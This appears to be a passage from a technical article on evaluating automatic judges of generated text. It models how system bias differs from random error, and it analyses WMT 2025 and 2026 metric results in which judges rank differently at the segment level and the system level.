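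Random errors largely cancel when a judge's scores are averaged over a test set, which is enough to explain why a single judge can agree with people more closely on whole systems than on single outputs. But averaging doesn't explain why one judge can do better than another on single outputs and worse on whole systems. If the judges differed only in random error, the one with smaller errors would do better at both levels. The reversal must therefore involve an error that averaging doesn't remove. The simplest candidate is *system bias*, a judge's consistent tendency to score one system higher or lower than people do.

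### A model of the judge's score

As before, Y_ij is the human score of system i's output on segment j, and F_ij is the judge's score. Suppose that

F_ij = a + b·Y_ij + s_i + t_j + e_ij

The constants a and b convert the human scale to the judge's scale. The system bias s_i raises or lowers every score for system i, perhaps because of its formatting. The segment effect t_j raises or lowers every score on segment j, as when a judge gives low scores to all translations of long sentences. The random error e_ij differs for each output, averages zero and has standard deviation σ.

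To compare two outputs for the same input, subtract one score from the other:

F_1j − F_2j = b(Y_1j − Y_2j) + (s_1 − s_2) + (e_1j − e_2j)

Both a and t_j cancel. If a judge is too harsh on long sentences, the harshness therefore doesn't affect its comparisons between translations of the same sentence, but it does affect a correlation pooled over all inputs.

Averaging over M segments gives

F̄_1 − F̄_2 = b(Ȳ_1 − Ȳ_2) + (s_1 − s_2) + (ē_1 − ē_2)

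Each average error has a variance of σ²/M, so their difference has a variance of 2σ²/M, which shrinks as the number of segments, M, grows. But the term s_1 − s_2 doesn't depend on M.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that a judge's bias can change how systems rank if it inflates some systems' scores more than others', but not if it inflates them all equally.

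### Two judges that change places

System 1's outputs are better than system 2's by an average of 0.2 points per segment. The gap has a standard deviation of 1 point, so system 2 still produces the better output for 42% of segments. The test set is a random sample of 500 segments.

Judge A has a random error of 2 points per score and no bias. Judge B has a random error of 0.5 points per score but favours system 2 by 0.3 points. For both judges, b is 1 and all errors are independent and normally distributed.

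| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance in a difference, 2σ² | 8 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the judge's differences, √(1 + 2σ²) | 3 | 1.22 |
| Correlation with the true differences | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| **Picks the better output** | **61%** | **78%** |
| Expected difference between the averages | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Standard deviation of that difference, 500 segments | 3/√500 = 0.134 | 1.22/√500 = 0.055 |
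| Expected difference in standard deviations | 1.49 | −1.83 |
| **Orders the systems correctly** | **93%** | **3%** |

The percentages for single outputs come from a standard formula. If two normal variables have mean zero and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This gives 60.8% for A and 80.4% for B. Because the means here are not quite zero, the results are about 61% and 78%. For systems, the probability is the share of a normal curve that lies above zero.

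On single outputs, B's bias toward system 2 only lowers how often it picks the better one from 81% to 78%. The effect is small because the bias is small compared with the typical difference between two outputs, and because it helps B whenever system 2's output is better. When the outputs are a full point apart, B is right 84% of the time if system 1's is better and 97% if system 2's is. After averaging, the true difference between the systems is only 0.2 points, so a bias of 0.3 decides which system B ranks higher.

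The direction of the bias matters too. If B favoured system 1 by 0.3 points, it would almost always order the systems correctly, but partly because of the bias. If the bias were equally likely to favour either system, B would correctly order about 52% of many pairs of systems with a true gap of 0.2 points.

### When the reversal disappears

The next table varies the gap between the systems and the number of segments, with everything else unchanged. Each cell shows how often A orders the systems correctly, followed by how often B does.

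| True gap | 50 segments | 500 segments | 5,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% / 12% | 77% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| 0.2 | 68% / 28% | 93% / 3% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.3 | 76% / 50% | 99% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
| 0.4 | 83% / 72% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.6 | 92% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

If the gap between the systems is smaller than B's bias of 0.3, adding segments makes B more likely to rank them in the wrong order. If the gap equals the bias, B's ranking is no better than chance at any sample size. More segments improve B's ranking only if the gap is larger than 0.3.

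The reversal disappears when B becomes at least as reliable as A on systems, which happens when

gap / 3 = (gap − 0.3) / 1.22

or at a gap of about 0.51. √M would multiply both sides of this equation, so the number of segments doesn't change the crossing point. Above it, B is better at both levels, although with 500 segments both judges are right so often that nobody would notice.

### How much of real judges' error is bias

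In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) separated the two kinds of error by resampling WMT's translation data from 2016 to 2019. They estimated how often each judge would still order a pair of systems wrongly with unlimited segments and no noise in the human scores. BERTScore ordered 10.2% of the 1,324 pairs wrongly, and an estimated 8.6% would still have been wrong under those conditions. For BLEU, the figures were 14.1% and 12.7%. For a version of ROUGE on a set of summaries, they were 29.6% and 29.4%.

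Scoring more outputs would therefore have helped these judges very little. The translation test sets already had more than a thousand outputs per system, so little random error was left to remove. The summary set had only 100 per system, but random error in ROUGE's scores still added less than one percentage point to its error rate. Bias toward particular systems may not explain all the remaining errors, since a judge that measures the wrong quality would also make persistent errors. The estimates also treat the average human rating as correct, although most of these ratings came from crowdworkers and researchers rather than professional translators.

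Persistent bias also makes a judge's results look more certain than they are. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, to compute 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference that human raters found. Another judge, MetricX, sometimes detected a real difference less often with 880 segments than human raters did with 80. Random error alone could not explain this if MetricX were as sensitive to differences as the human raters.

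In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) looked for the same effect in chat models. Five LLM judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. For 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and checked whether at least 95% of the samples of a given size ranked the two models as humans did. Two judges met this standard with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight. The other three judges failed at every sample size on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively. These failures are not all proof of bias, because some may come from judges that found almost no difference between the two models and would have needed far more verdicts.

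*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested whether choosing better comparisons can make up for a judge's bias. A Llama judge had 120 queries to find the best items in a set. Choosing more informative queries raised the share of the best items found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the bias raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Without the correction, the extra information helped little because it made the estimate of a wrong ranking more precise.

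### Correlations of averages

The same problem is well known in social statistics. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations at the individual level with correlations between regional percentages. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 for individuals, 0.77 for states and 0.95 for nine large regions. Immigrants were more often illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.62).

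Robinson worked out how these correlations are related. Applied to a judge, with outputs in place of people and systems in place of regions, the relation is

r = η_F·η_Y·r_sys + √(1 − η_F²)·√(1 − η_Y²)·r_within

Here r is the correlation pooled over all outputs, r_sys is the correlation of the system averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each system's average from its scores. η_Y² is the share of variance in the human scores that is due to differences between systems, and η_F² is the same share for the judge's scores.

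In the invented table of three systems and four segments that introduced the two levels, η_Y² is 0.30 and η_F² is 0.24. The system averages correlate at 0.98, but the correlation within systems is only 0.09. The formula gives 0.26 + 0.06 = 0.32, which is the pooled correlation reported for that table.

The two weights explain why a segment-level correlation is such weak evidence about systems. If the system accounts for 27% of the variance in both sets of scores, the average share in the SummEval experts' ratings, r_sys has a weight of 0.27 and r_within a weight of 0.73. Two judges can then have the same pooled correlation but very different system-level ones. Robinson warned researchers who had only group averages against using them to draw conclusions about individuals. A validator can make that mistake, and also the opposite one of choosing a judge for ranking systems by its agreement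 on single outputs.

### Small gaps between strong systems

With more than two systems, the model gives a formula for the expected system-level correlation. Let V be the variance of the systems' true averages and S the variance of the biases. If bias is unrelated to quality and b is 1, then

r_sys = √(V / (V + S + σ²/M))

The table applies this to judges like A and B, each scoring 500 segments. B's bias now varies between systems, typically differing by 0.3 points between any two (S = 0.045). The within-input correlation uses the same kind of formula, but adds the variation between outputs to V and does not divide σ² by M.

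| | Within inputs | Between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems far apart (standard deviation 0.5): A | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Systems far apart: B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systems close together (standard deviation 0.1): A | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Systems close together: B | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Both judges appear to rank systems very well when the systems are far apart, and averaging is enough to explain A's rise from 0.40 to 0.98. Both do worse when the systems are close, but B's drop is much larger. Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near zero on close pairs of summarisers, which fits this pattern, though noise in the human rankings could also explain the low correlation.

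The noise in human scores for whole systems is hard to remove. Wei and Jia calculated that distinguishing two translation systems that differ by one point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 ratings, even if the rater makes no random errors. In WMT's 2019 round, the top five Chinese–English systems were less than three points apart. When the judge and the human raters disagree about systems this close, either may be wrong.

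A judge can also misrank systems that are stronger than it is. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. Two systems get all of those questions right. The first also gets half of the remaining questions right, so its true accuracy is 90%, while the second gets three quarters of them right, so its true accuracy is 95%. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever a system is right and the judge is not, so it scores the first system at 90% and the second at 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is completely reversed whenever every system correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real systems don't meet this condition so neatly, but the ranking of ten leading models on a knowledge test still changed a great deal when their answers were marked against those of Llama 3 70B, which was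 79% accurate.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement on single outputs guarantees little about how systems are ranked. If a judge's yes-or-no verdicts are correct on a share r of each system's outputs, its errors could all raise one system's score and all lower another's. The judge is therefore certain to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. This is the worst case, and most judges will do better, but we can't tell how much better from the agreement rate alone.

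### Other ways for the levels to come apart

**Errors shared across segments.** The variance of 2σ²/M assumes that errors on different segments are independent. Segments from the same document share a topic and style, so a judge may repeat a mistake throughout the document. Suppose the 500 segments come from 25 documents of 20 segments each, and judge A's errors for one system have a correlation of 0.2 within a document. The error variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and A orders the systems correctly 76% of the time instead of 93%. Its accuracy on single outputs doesn't change. Adding documents would help much more than adding segments from the same documents.

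If a judge's error depends on something a system does in all its outputs, such as writing long answers, the error becomes part of s_i, and averaging over more documents will not remove it. Using several judges may not help. *CARE* (2026) describes judges whose errors are correlated because they all respond to features such as verbosity and formality, so averaging their scores keeps the shared bias.

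A judge that gives only "pass" or "fail" can't rank two outputs that both pass. Suppose it passes 90% of system 1's outputs and 85% of system 2's, independently. The two outputs then get the same score on 78% of segments. Yet with 500 segments, comparing pass rates puts the systems in the right order about 99% of the time, provided the pass rates reflect real quality. A judge with coarse scores can therefore agree with human ratings less than a finer judge does on segments, but equally well on systems. If nearly all outputs from two strong systems pass, however, their pass rates will also hide most of the difference in quality.

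**Differences between meta-metrics.** The ranking of judges can also change between levels because each level uses a different statistic. Pooled correlation is higher for a judge whose scores track the difficulty of the input, but tracking difficulty doesn't help rank systems that all answered the same inputs. Credit for ties can decide which judge does better at the segment level but hardly matter when comparing system averages.

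Other segment-level measures are barely affected by system bias. In the worked example, the expected PDP is 0.34 for judge A and 0.78 for judge B, and removing B's bias would raise its score only to 0.82. But if the human scores are accurate enough to leave no doubt about the order of the two systems, soft pairwise accuracy for that pair would typically be about 0.93 for A and 0.03 for B. DiIanni and Deutsch intended PDP to leave such bias to system-level measures, so a validator who uses PDP also needs a system-level measure.

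### Finding out which cause is at work

To look for system bias, plot each system's average judge score against its average human score, fit a straight line, and compute the residuals:

residual_i = F̄_i − (â + b̂·Ȳ_i)

A positive residual means the judge rates the system higher than its human score predicts. Dividing the residual by b̂ converts it to the scale of the human scores. With few systems, a strongly favoured one can pull the line towards itself, so it is safer to fit the line without the system being examined.

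Some of each residual is random. Computing the residuals separately on two random halves of the segments shows how much, because biases will repeat across the halves while random errors will differ. In the worked example, where the scales are known to match, B's difference between the systems would be about 0.3 points below the human one, with a standard error of √(0.5/500) = 0.03. For A, the expected discrepancy is zero, with a standard error of 0.13.

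von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, compute residuals in another way. They fit one rising curve that converts judge scores to expected human scores, using the outputs of all systems together. They then apply it to each system's outputs and compare the average with the human average. On WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, the learned metric XCOMET overrated the weakest system, NLLB-Greedy, by 2.0 MQM points and underrated the strongest, Lan-BridgeMT, by 0.8. They conclude that such dependence on the system is the cause of the discrepancy between segment-level correlations and system rankings.

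However, their residuals mix bias with random error. A curve fitted to noisy scores pulls every prediction towards the overall average, so good systems look underrated and bad ones overrated even if the judge has no bias. If a judge gave random scores, the curve would be flat and the residuals would span the full range of the human averages, which is about 4.5 points in these data. BLEU's span was 4.2. When von Däniken and colleagues split one system's ratings into halves and treated them as separate systems, they found much smaller spans. This rules out a small sample as the explanation, but not the pull towards the average, because both halves have about the same quality.

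XCOMET ranked the system ONLINE-M 15th and last, while people ranked it 12th, yet it counts as overrated by 0.5 points. Measured against a straight line through the published averages, ONLINE-M is underrated by 1.0 points and NLLB-Greedy is overrated by 0.8, which is consistent with the change in their ranks. XCOMET is probably biased in favor of NLLB-Greedy, since it also ranked that system higher than people did in the other two language pairs.

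The slope of a judge's scores against true accuracy can also look like bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and therefore overrates systems with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above. A system that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. But all systems lie on one line with a slope of 0.6, so their order doesn't change.

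The judge's ranking of systems is no longer reliable if its error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls comparing models more fragile than scoring one because of this risk. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers from each. If it accepts 30% of the first system's wrong answers but 50% of the second's, because the second's are more convincing, it scores the first system at 78% and the second at 82%.

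For votes, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as the difference between a system's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people, averaged over its opponents. Some judges give more extreme win rates than people do, turning a human 80% into more than 90%, which makes every strong system look favoured. The paper therefore fits a curve to the win rates and measures bias as the deviation from that curve, much as the straight line above allows for the slope.

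The next plot groups pairs of systems by how far apart people rate them and shows the judge's pairwise accuracy in each group. If the errors are random, a larger test set raises accuracy even for small gaps. But if the differences in bias between systems have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, then however many segments there are, the judge correctly orders at most 63% of pairs with a true gap of 0.1 and 84% of those with a gap of 0.3. Drawing the plot twice, once with a quarter of the segments and once with all of them, helps distinguish the two cases.

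| Residuals | Accuracy against gap size | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Small, and different in the two halves | Low for small gaps, but rises with more segments | Random error |
| Large for a few systems, and the same in both halves | Low for gaps smaller than the residuals, whatever the number of segments | System bias |
| Small, around a line with a slope below 1 | As for random error | Compressed scores, harmless for ranking |
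| Negative for the best systems, where the points level off | Low among the best systems, high elsewhere | Scores near their maximum, or a judge weaker than the systems |
| Same in random halves, different in other documents or topics | Changes with the choice of inputs | Errors shared within a document or topic |
| Similar for several unrelated judges | Low for the same pairs under every judge | Shared bias, or errors in the human scores |

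A single ranking statistic can't replace these plots. In Han and Kim's study, Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. But every value was within the range expected if the judge had disagreed with humans just as often but at random, because chance can greatly affect a ranking of only nine systems. Han and Kim had to compare the judges' and voters' preferences developer by developer to see that some judges favoured particular developers' models.

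The last row of the table, which is the hardest to interpret, covers contests where three of the judges all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of these contests, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim decline to call this shared bias, because each contest had only one voter and competent judges would all disagree with an unusual vote. Such votes average out when whole models are compared, and the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models whose human order was statistically significant.

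### What the model leaves out

The model gives each system one fixed bias, but a judge may favour a system only on some inputs. If a third of the requests are for code, a bias of 0.9 points on those requests and none on the rest averages 0.3. The same judge would have no bias on a test set without requests for code and a bias of 0.9 on a test set with only requests for code. The residuals are therefore valid only for a similar mix of inputs, and are worth computing separately for each main type of input.

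In the model, random error also has the same spread for every output, and the two scales are related linearly. Real judges may be less precise on long or very good outputs, and their scores often bunch near the top. Other assumptions would change the percentages for judges A and B, but a bias larger than the true gap would still put the systems in the wrong order on a large enough test set.

Most importantly, the model treats Y_ij as correct. If raters consistently favour one system, an impartial judge will appear biased against it, and the residuals can't show whether the bias is in the raters or the judge. Wei and Jia describe a pair of translation systems on which WMT's first human evaluation contradicted most of the automatic judges. A later human evaluation of the two systems supported the judges.

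## Translation: where the two levels have ranked judges differently

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) subtitled their report on that year's WMT competition for judges *Segment-Level and Strong MT Systems Pose Big Challenges*. Mathur and colleagues later found that small samples may explain much of the trouble with strong systems. Single segments, however, have remained hard to judge.

The first GPT-4 judges did much better on whole systems than on single translations. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced the LLM judge GEMBA. On WMT's 2022 data, the GPT-4 version ordered 89.8% of system pairs as people did, compared with 85.0% for MetricX XXL, the best learned metric. Kocmi and Federmann claimed this success only for whole systems. On single English–German translations, the same judge came only 15th of 18 under the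 older version of Kendall's tau.

A later version, GEMBA-MQM, was among the best judges of systems in WMT's 2023 round, but its rank on single translations depended on how the correlation grouped them. In 2024, metrics trained on human ratings led overall, and XCOMET stayed ahead of the LLM judge GEMBA-ESA on English–German segments.

### The 2025 results

In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues used harder and longer texts than before. The sources were selected with a program that predicts how difficult a text is to translate, and most segments were as long as a paragraph. People rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from one another. Raters used error span annotation (ESA) for 14 of the 16 language pairs, with two independent scores for each translation, and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese.

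The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), and the segment-level measure is tie-calibrated accuracy. The numbers in brackets are ranks. Judges share a rank if the organisers' significance tests put them in the same group.

| | Sees the reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
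| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | 0.833 (2) | 0.499 (16) |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 (3) | 0.533 (9) |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 0.730 (7) | 0.176 (38) |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 (8) | 0.539 (7) |
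| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |

The first five judges and Llama 4 Maverick are LLM judges. Both versions of TASER prompt OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that large language models judged whole systems well, but that reference-based baselines beat them on single segments. GPT-4.1 tied for first on systems but came 18th on segments. Llama 4 Maverick came last on segments, below a sentinel metric that sees only the source text (0.193), yet its system averages agreed with people's better than COMET-22's did.

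String-overlap metrics could not be used on English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two language pairs without references. On these pairs, TASER-Ref, run without a reference, and GEMBA-v2 took the top two places at both levels. TASER-Ref ranked first on segments, with 0.528 to GEMBA-v2's 0.512, and GEMBA-v2 ranked first on systems, with 0.764 to TASER-Ref's 0.738.

### How consistent the reversal was

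The averages could hide large differences between languages, so here are some of the separate results for chrF and GPT-4.1.

| | Segments: chrF | Segments: GPT-4.1 | Systems: chrF | Systems: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 0.556 | 0.464 | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| English–Czech | 0.550 | 0.469 | 0.772 | 0.869 |
| English–Russian | 0.492 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.665 | 0.563 | 0.847 | 0.777 |
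| English–Japanese | 0.525 | 0.454 | 0.813 | 0.761 |
| English–Korean | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.852 | 0.877 |

GPT-4.1 did worse than chrF on segments in 13 of the 14 language pairs and better on systems in 11. If the two judges were equally good and the language pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen about once in 550 times, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about once in 17. The pairs are not fully independent, because many share source texts and translation systems. GPT-4.1's deficit on segments is clear, but its lead on systems might not hold for every new set of languages.

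GPT-4.1 agreed less than chrF with the second set of ESA scores on segments in all 12 language pairs with references, but agreed more on systems in nine of them. The first set gives the same counts for those 12 pairs, so the reversal doesn't depend on which set is the standard.

### The organisers' explanation

Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the simple metrics did so well. The texts were harder and longer, there were fewer segments to score, and both the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than in earlier rounds. They ruled out SPA as a cause by replacing it with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which hardly changed the system-level scores.

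The results by language can test the suggestion about variety. The organisers name three target languages for which some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. For example, translations meant for Egyptian Arabic were often in Modern Standard Arabic, and some Serbian ones used Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. These are the segment-level averages without those three languages.

| | All 14 language pairs | Without Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian |
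|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.540 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.535 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.549 | 0.546 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.539 | 0.548 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.477 |

On the remaining 11 pairs, the learned metric MetricX-25-Ref and the LLM judge TASER-Ref score slightly higher than YiSi-1. These differences are too small to establish a new ranking, but they show that the simple metrics' lead over the best trained and prompted judges came from a few unusual languages. MetricX-25-Ref did especially badly on Arabic, where its 0.370 was about what it would have scored by rating every pair a tie. A translation in the wrong dialect probably shares fewer words with the Egyptian reference, which would lower its chrF score.

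The variety of languages doesn't explain GPT-4.1's low score, however, since GPT-4.1 stays about six points behind chrF. Having fewer segments doesn't explain it either, because that would add random error without favouring chrF in 13 of 14 language pairs. Length and difficulty could still matter, but every language pair had long, difficult texts, so comparing languages can't show whether they do.

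### Ties and references

Tied scores are a more likely cause of GPT-4.1's deficit. The organisers asked the general-purpose models for a whole number and described only four points on the scale (0, 33, 66 and 100), so a model could easily give several translations the same score. Tie calibration, which can merge scores that are close together, can't separate scores that are already equal.

Results on English–Czech show how much this can lower a judge's accuracy. Tie calibration can always set the threshold wide enough to count every pair as a tie, so a judge's accuracy shouldn't fall below the share of pairs that people rated equal. The lowest accuracy on English–Czech was 5.3%, so people rated at most about 5% of the pairs equal. Random scores without any ties would therefore have been right on about 47% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on 46.9% and Claude 4 on only 28.1%.

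Claude 4 was better at telling translations apart than its segment-level score suggests, because its averages ranked the English–Czech systems more accurately than any other judge's did (SPA 0.880). Unless it ordered translations worse than chance, it must have given equal scores to more than a third of the pairs. Almost all of those ties counted as mistakes at the segment level but did little harm to the system averages.

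The English–Korean results also support this. MQM produces many ties, and human raters tied about 46% of the translation pairs for English–Korean. It was the only one of the 14 language pairs where GPT-4.1 beat chrF on segments, and GPT-4.1 shared first place with TASER-Ref.

GEMBA-v2 runs GPT-4.1 mini ten times on each translation and combines the results, which should make exact ties rarer (Junczys-Dowmunt, *GEMBA V2*, 2025). It scored higher than the larger GPT-4.1 on segments (0.533 versus 0.489) but lower on systems (0.811 versus 0.849). GEMBA-v2 also asks the model to list errors instead of simply giving a score, so the gain on segments may not come entirely from the repeated runs.

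Access to a reference translation accounts for another part of the gap. TASER-Ref and TASER-No-Ref use the same language model, and adding the reference raised segment accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 but SPA only from 0.833 to 0.846. chrF and YiSi-1 were given the reference, while GPT-4.1 and the other general-purpose models were not, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the reference.

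Reference translations are not always reliable. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In five pairs, human raters ranked the reference above every translation system, and in the other three they ranked it much lower. The SPA of YiSi-1, BERTScore and the string-overlap metrics was about 0.15 lower on average in the second group. The drop came only from English–Russian and English–Chinese. On the third pair, Czech–German, YiSi-1 reached 0.899. Three language pairs are too few to show how much of the drop was caused by poor references.

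The LLM judges did best on a different segment-level test. In six language pairs, the organisers checked how well each judge identified catastrophic translations, defined as those with an ESA score below 10. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms. Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref had the best averages. On Serbian, Claude 4 scored 73% and chrF 17%, although chrF was far ahead on tie-calibrated accuracy, by 0.589 to 0.418. Each judge used the cut-off that worked best on the test data, so scores in live use would probably be lower.

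Claude 4's scores were therefore too coarse to order many similar translations but good enough to pick out terrible ones. In the 2025 round, LLM judges did badly at a segment-level task that required them to separate nearly every pair of translations, mostly without a reference. This result doesn't show that they are weak on segments in general.

### The 2026 results

In 2026 the best LLM judges led at both levels. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reproduces ten judges' scores from the organisers' findings, averaged over the eight priority language pairs. The segment-level measure is now the screen-based form of Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which correlates human and judge score differences between translations shown together.

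| | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10 | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Bytepop_pro10 combines several judges, spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and gemba-poly prompts the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored translations without references.

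These are only some of the judges. None of them is obviously a compact open LLM, although the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

These ten judges form 45 pairs, and 40 of the pairs are in the same order at both levels. The other five each involve one of two learned metrics, COMET-22 or XCOMET-XXL. COMET-22 is better than chrF, spBLEU and gemba-poly on segments but worse on systems, and the same is true of XCOMET-XXL against gemba-poly and BERTScore.

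The same reversal between COMET-22 and chrF appeared in 2025 in three language pairs, English–Czech, English–Korean and English–Chinese, where COMET-22 was ahead on segments but behind on systems. No language pair showed the opposite pattern. A bias towards particular systems could produce this. When Lavie and colleagues kept only translation systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned with automatic metrics, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and chrF's fell from 0.789 to 0.786, which removed most of the gap between them. Nobody has published the same check for 2026, so the explanation remains a guess for that year.

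### Which differences in 2026 are large enough to trust

*Hy-MT3* gives no significance tests for these scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.001 on segments and 0.004 on systems, so it makes sense to treat the two as equal. Their lead of about 0.135 over chrF on segments is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reversal between COMET-22 and chrF is less certain. COMET-22 leads by only 0.009 on segments and trails by 0.028 on systems. In 2025, a gap of about 0.015 in SPA was enough to separate DeepSeek V3 from the group above it, but that test covered 14 language pairs, and one language can change an average of eight substantially. For example, COMET-22 trailed chrF by 0.173 on English–Arabic in 2025, which alone would add 0.022 to the gap in such an average.

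XCOMET-XXL and gemba-poly are further apart, by 0.030 on segments and 0.062 on systems, and their order switches between the two levels. This is better evidence of a reversal, but without results for each language it's still impossible to say whether the reversal holds across languages.

The same caution applies to Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, which also runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the team's tests, it scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems. The short official prompt scored 0.736 and 0.924 with the same model, so the detailed rubric made little difference at either level.

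### Why the two years are hard to compare

It is tempting to conclude that LLM judges learned to score single translations between 2025 and 2026. But the test changed in almost every respect:

- PDP replaced tie-calibrated accuracy on segments, and *Hy-MT3* describes the new SPA as "source-based", so that measure may have changed a little too.
- WMT26 replaced the earlier ESA and MQM ratings with Contrastive ESA.
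- The references were corrected or selected machine translations instead of professional ones.
- The averages cover eight language pairs, only four of which were among the 14 in the 2025 averages.
- The leading judges run on newer language models.

The next table gives SPA for judges that didn't change between the rounds, to show how much the test itself affects the score. The middle column covers the four language pairs that both averages include (Czech–German and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic).

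| | 2025, 14 pairs | 2025, the four shared pairs | 2026, eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| COMET-22 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The choice of languages is enough to explain most of the rise for chrF and BERTScore, but less of it for the two learned metrics. GPT-4.1 had an SPA of 0.88 on the four shared pairs in 2025, so the best judges' 0.92 in 2026 may reflect only a modest improvement, or none.

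On segments, even judges that had not changed were ranked differently from one year to the next. BERTScore was level with chrF in 2025 but 0.105 behind it, on a different scale, in 2026. BERTScore itself had not become worse, so the difference must come from the measure, the ratings, the references or the languages.

A new reference that began as machine output may resemble some systems' translations more than others, and chrF would favour those systems. LLM judges that see no reference avoid this problem but may have a related bias. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that one such judge favoured corrected machine translations over translations people wrote from scratch. The corrected versions may have been better, and the judge may also prefer text that follows the structure of the source closely. According to the paper, only human ratings can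 separate the two explanations.

The change of measure matters most for LLM judges. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a tie between two translations that people scored differently counts as a full error. Under PDP, such a tie adds nothing to the correlation, but it lowers it far less if the human scores were close. A judge with coarse scores could therefore rise in the ranking without any change in its scores.

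Still, the new measure can't be the full explanation. Under the same measure in 2026, gemba-poly, which uses the 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B, was well behind chrF on segments (0.510 against 0.601) but almost level with it on systems (0.884 against 0.890). This suggests that the newer models or their prompts also helped Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on segments. But gemba-poly is only one judge, and its prompt may be poor.

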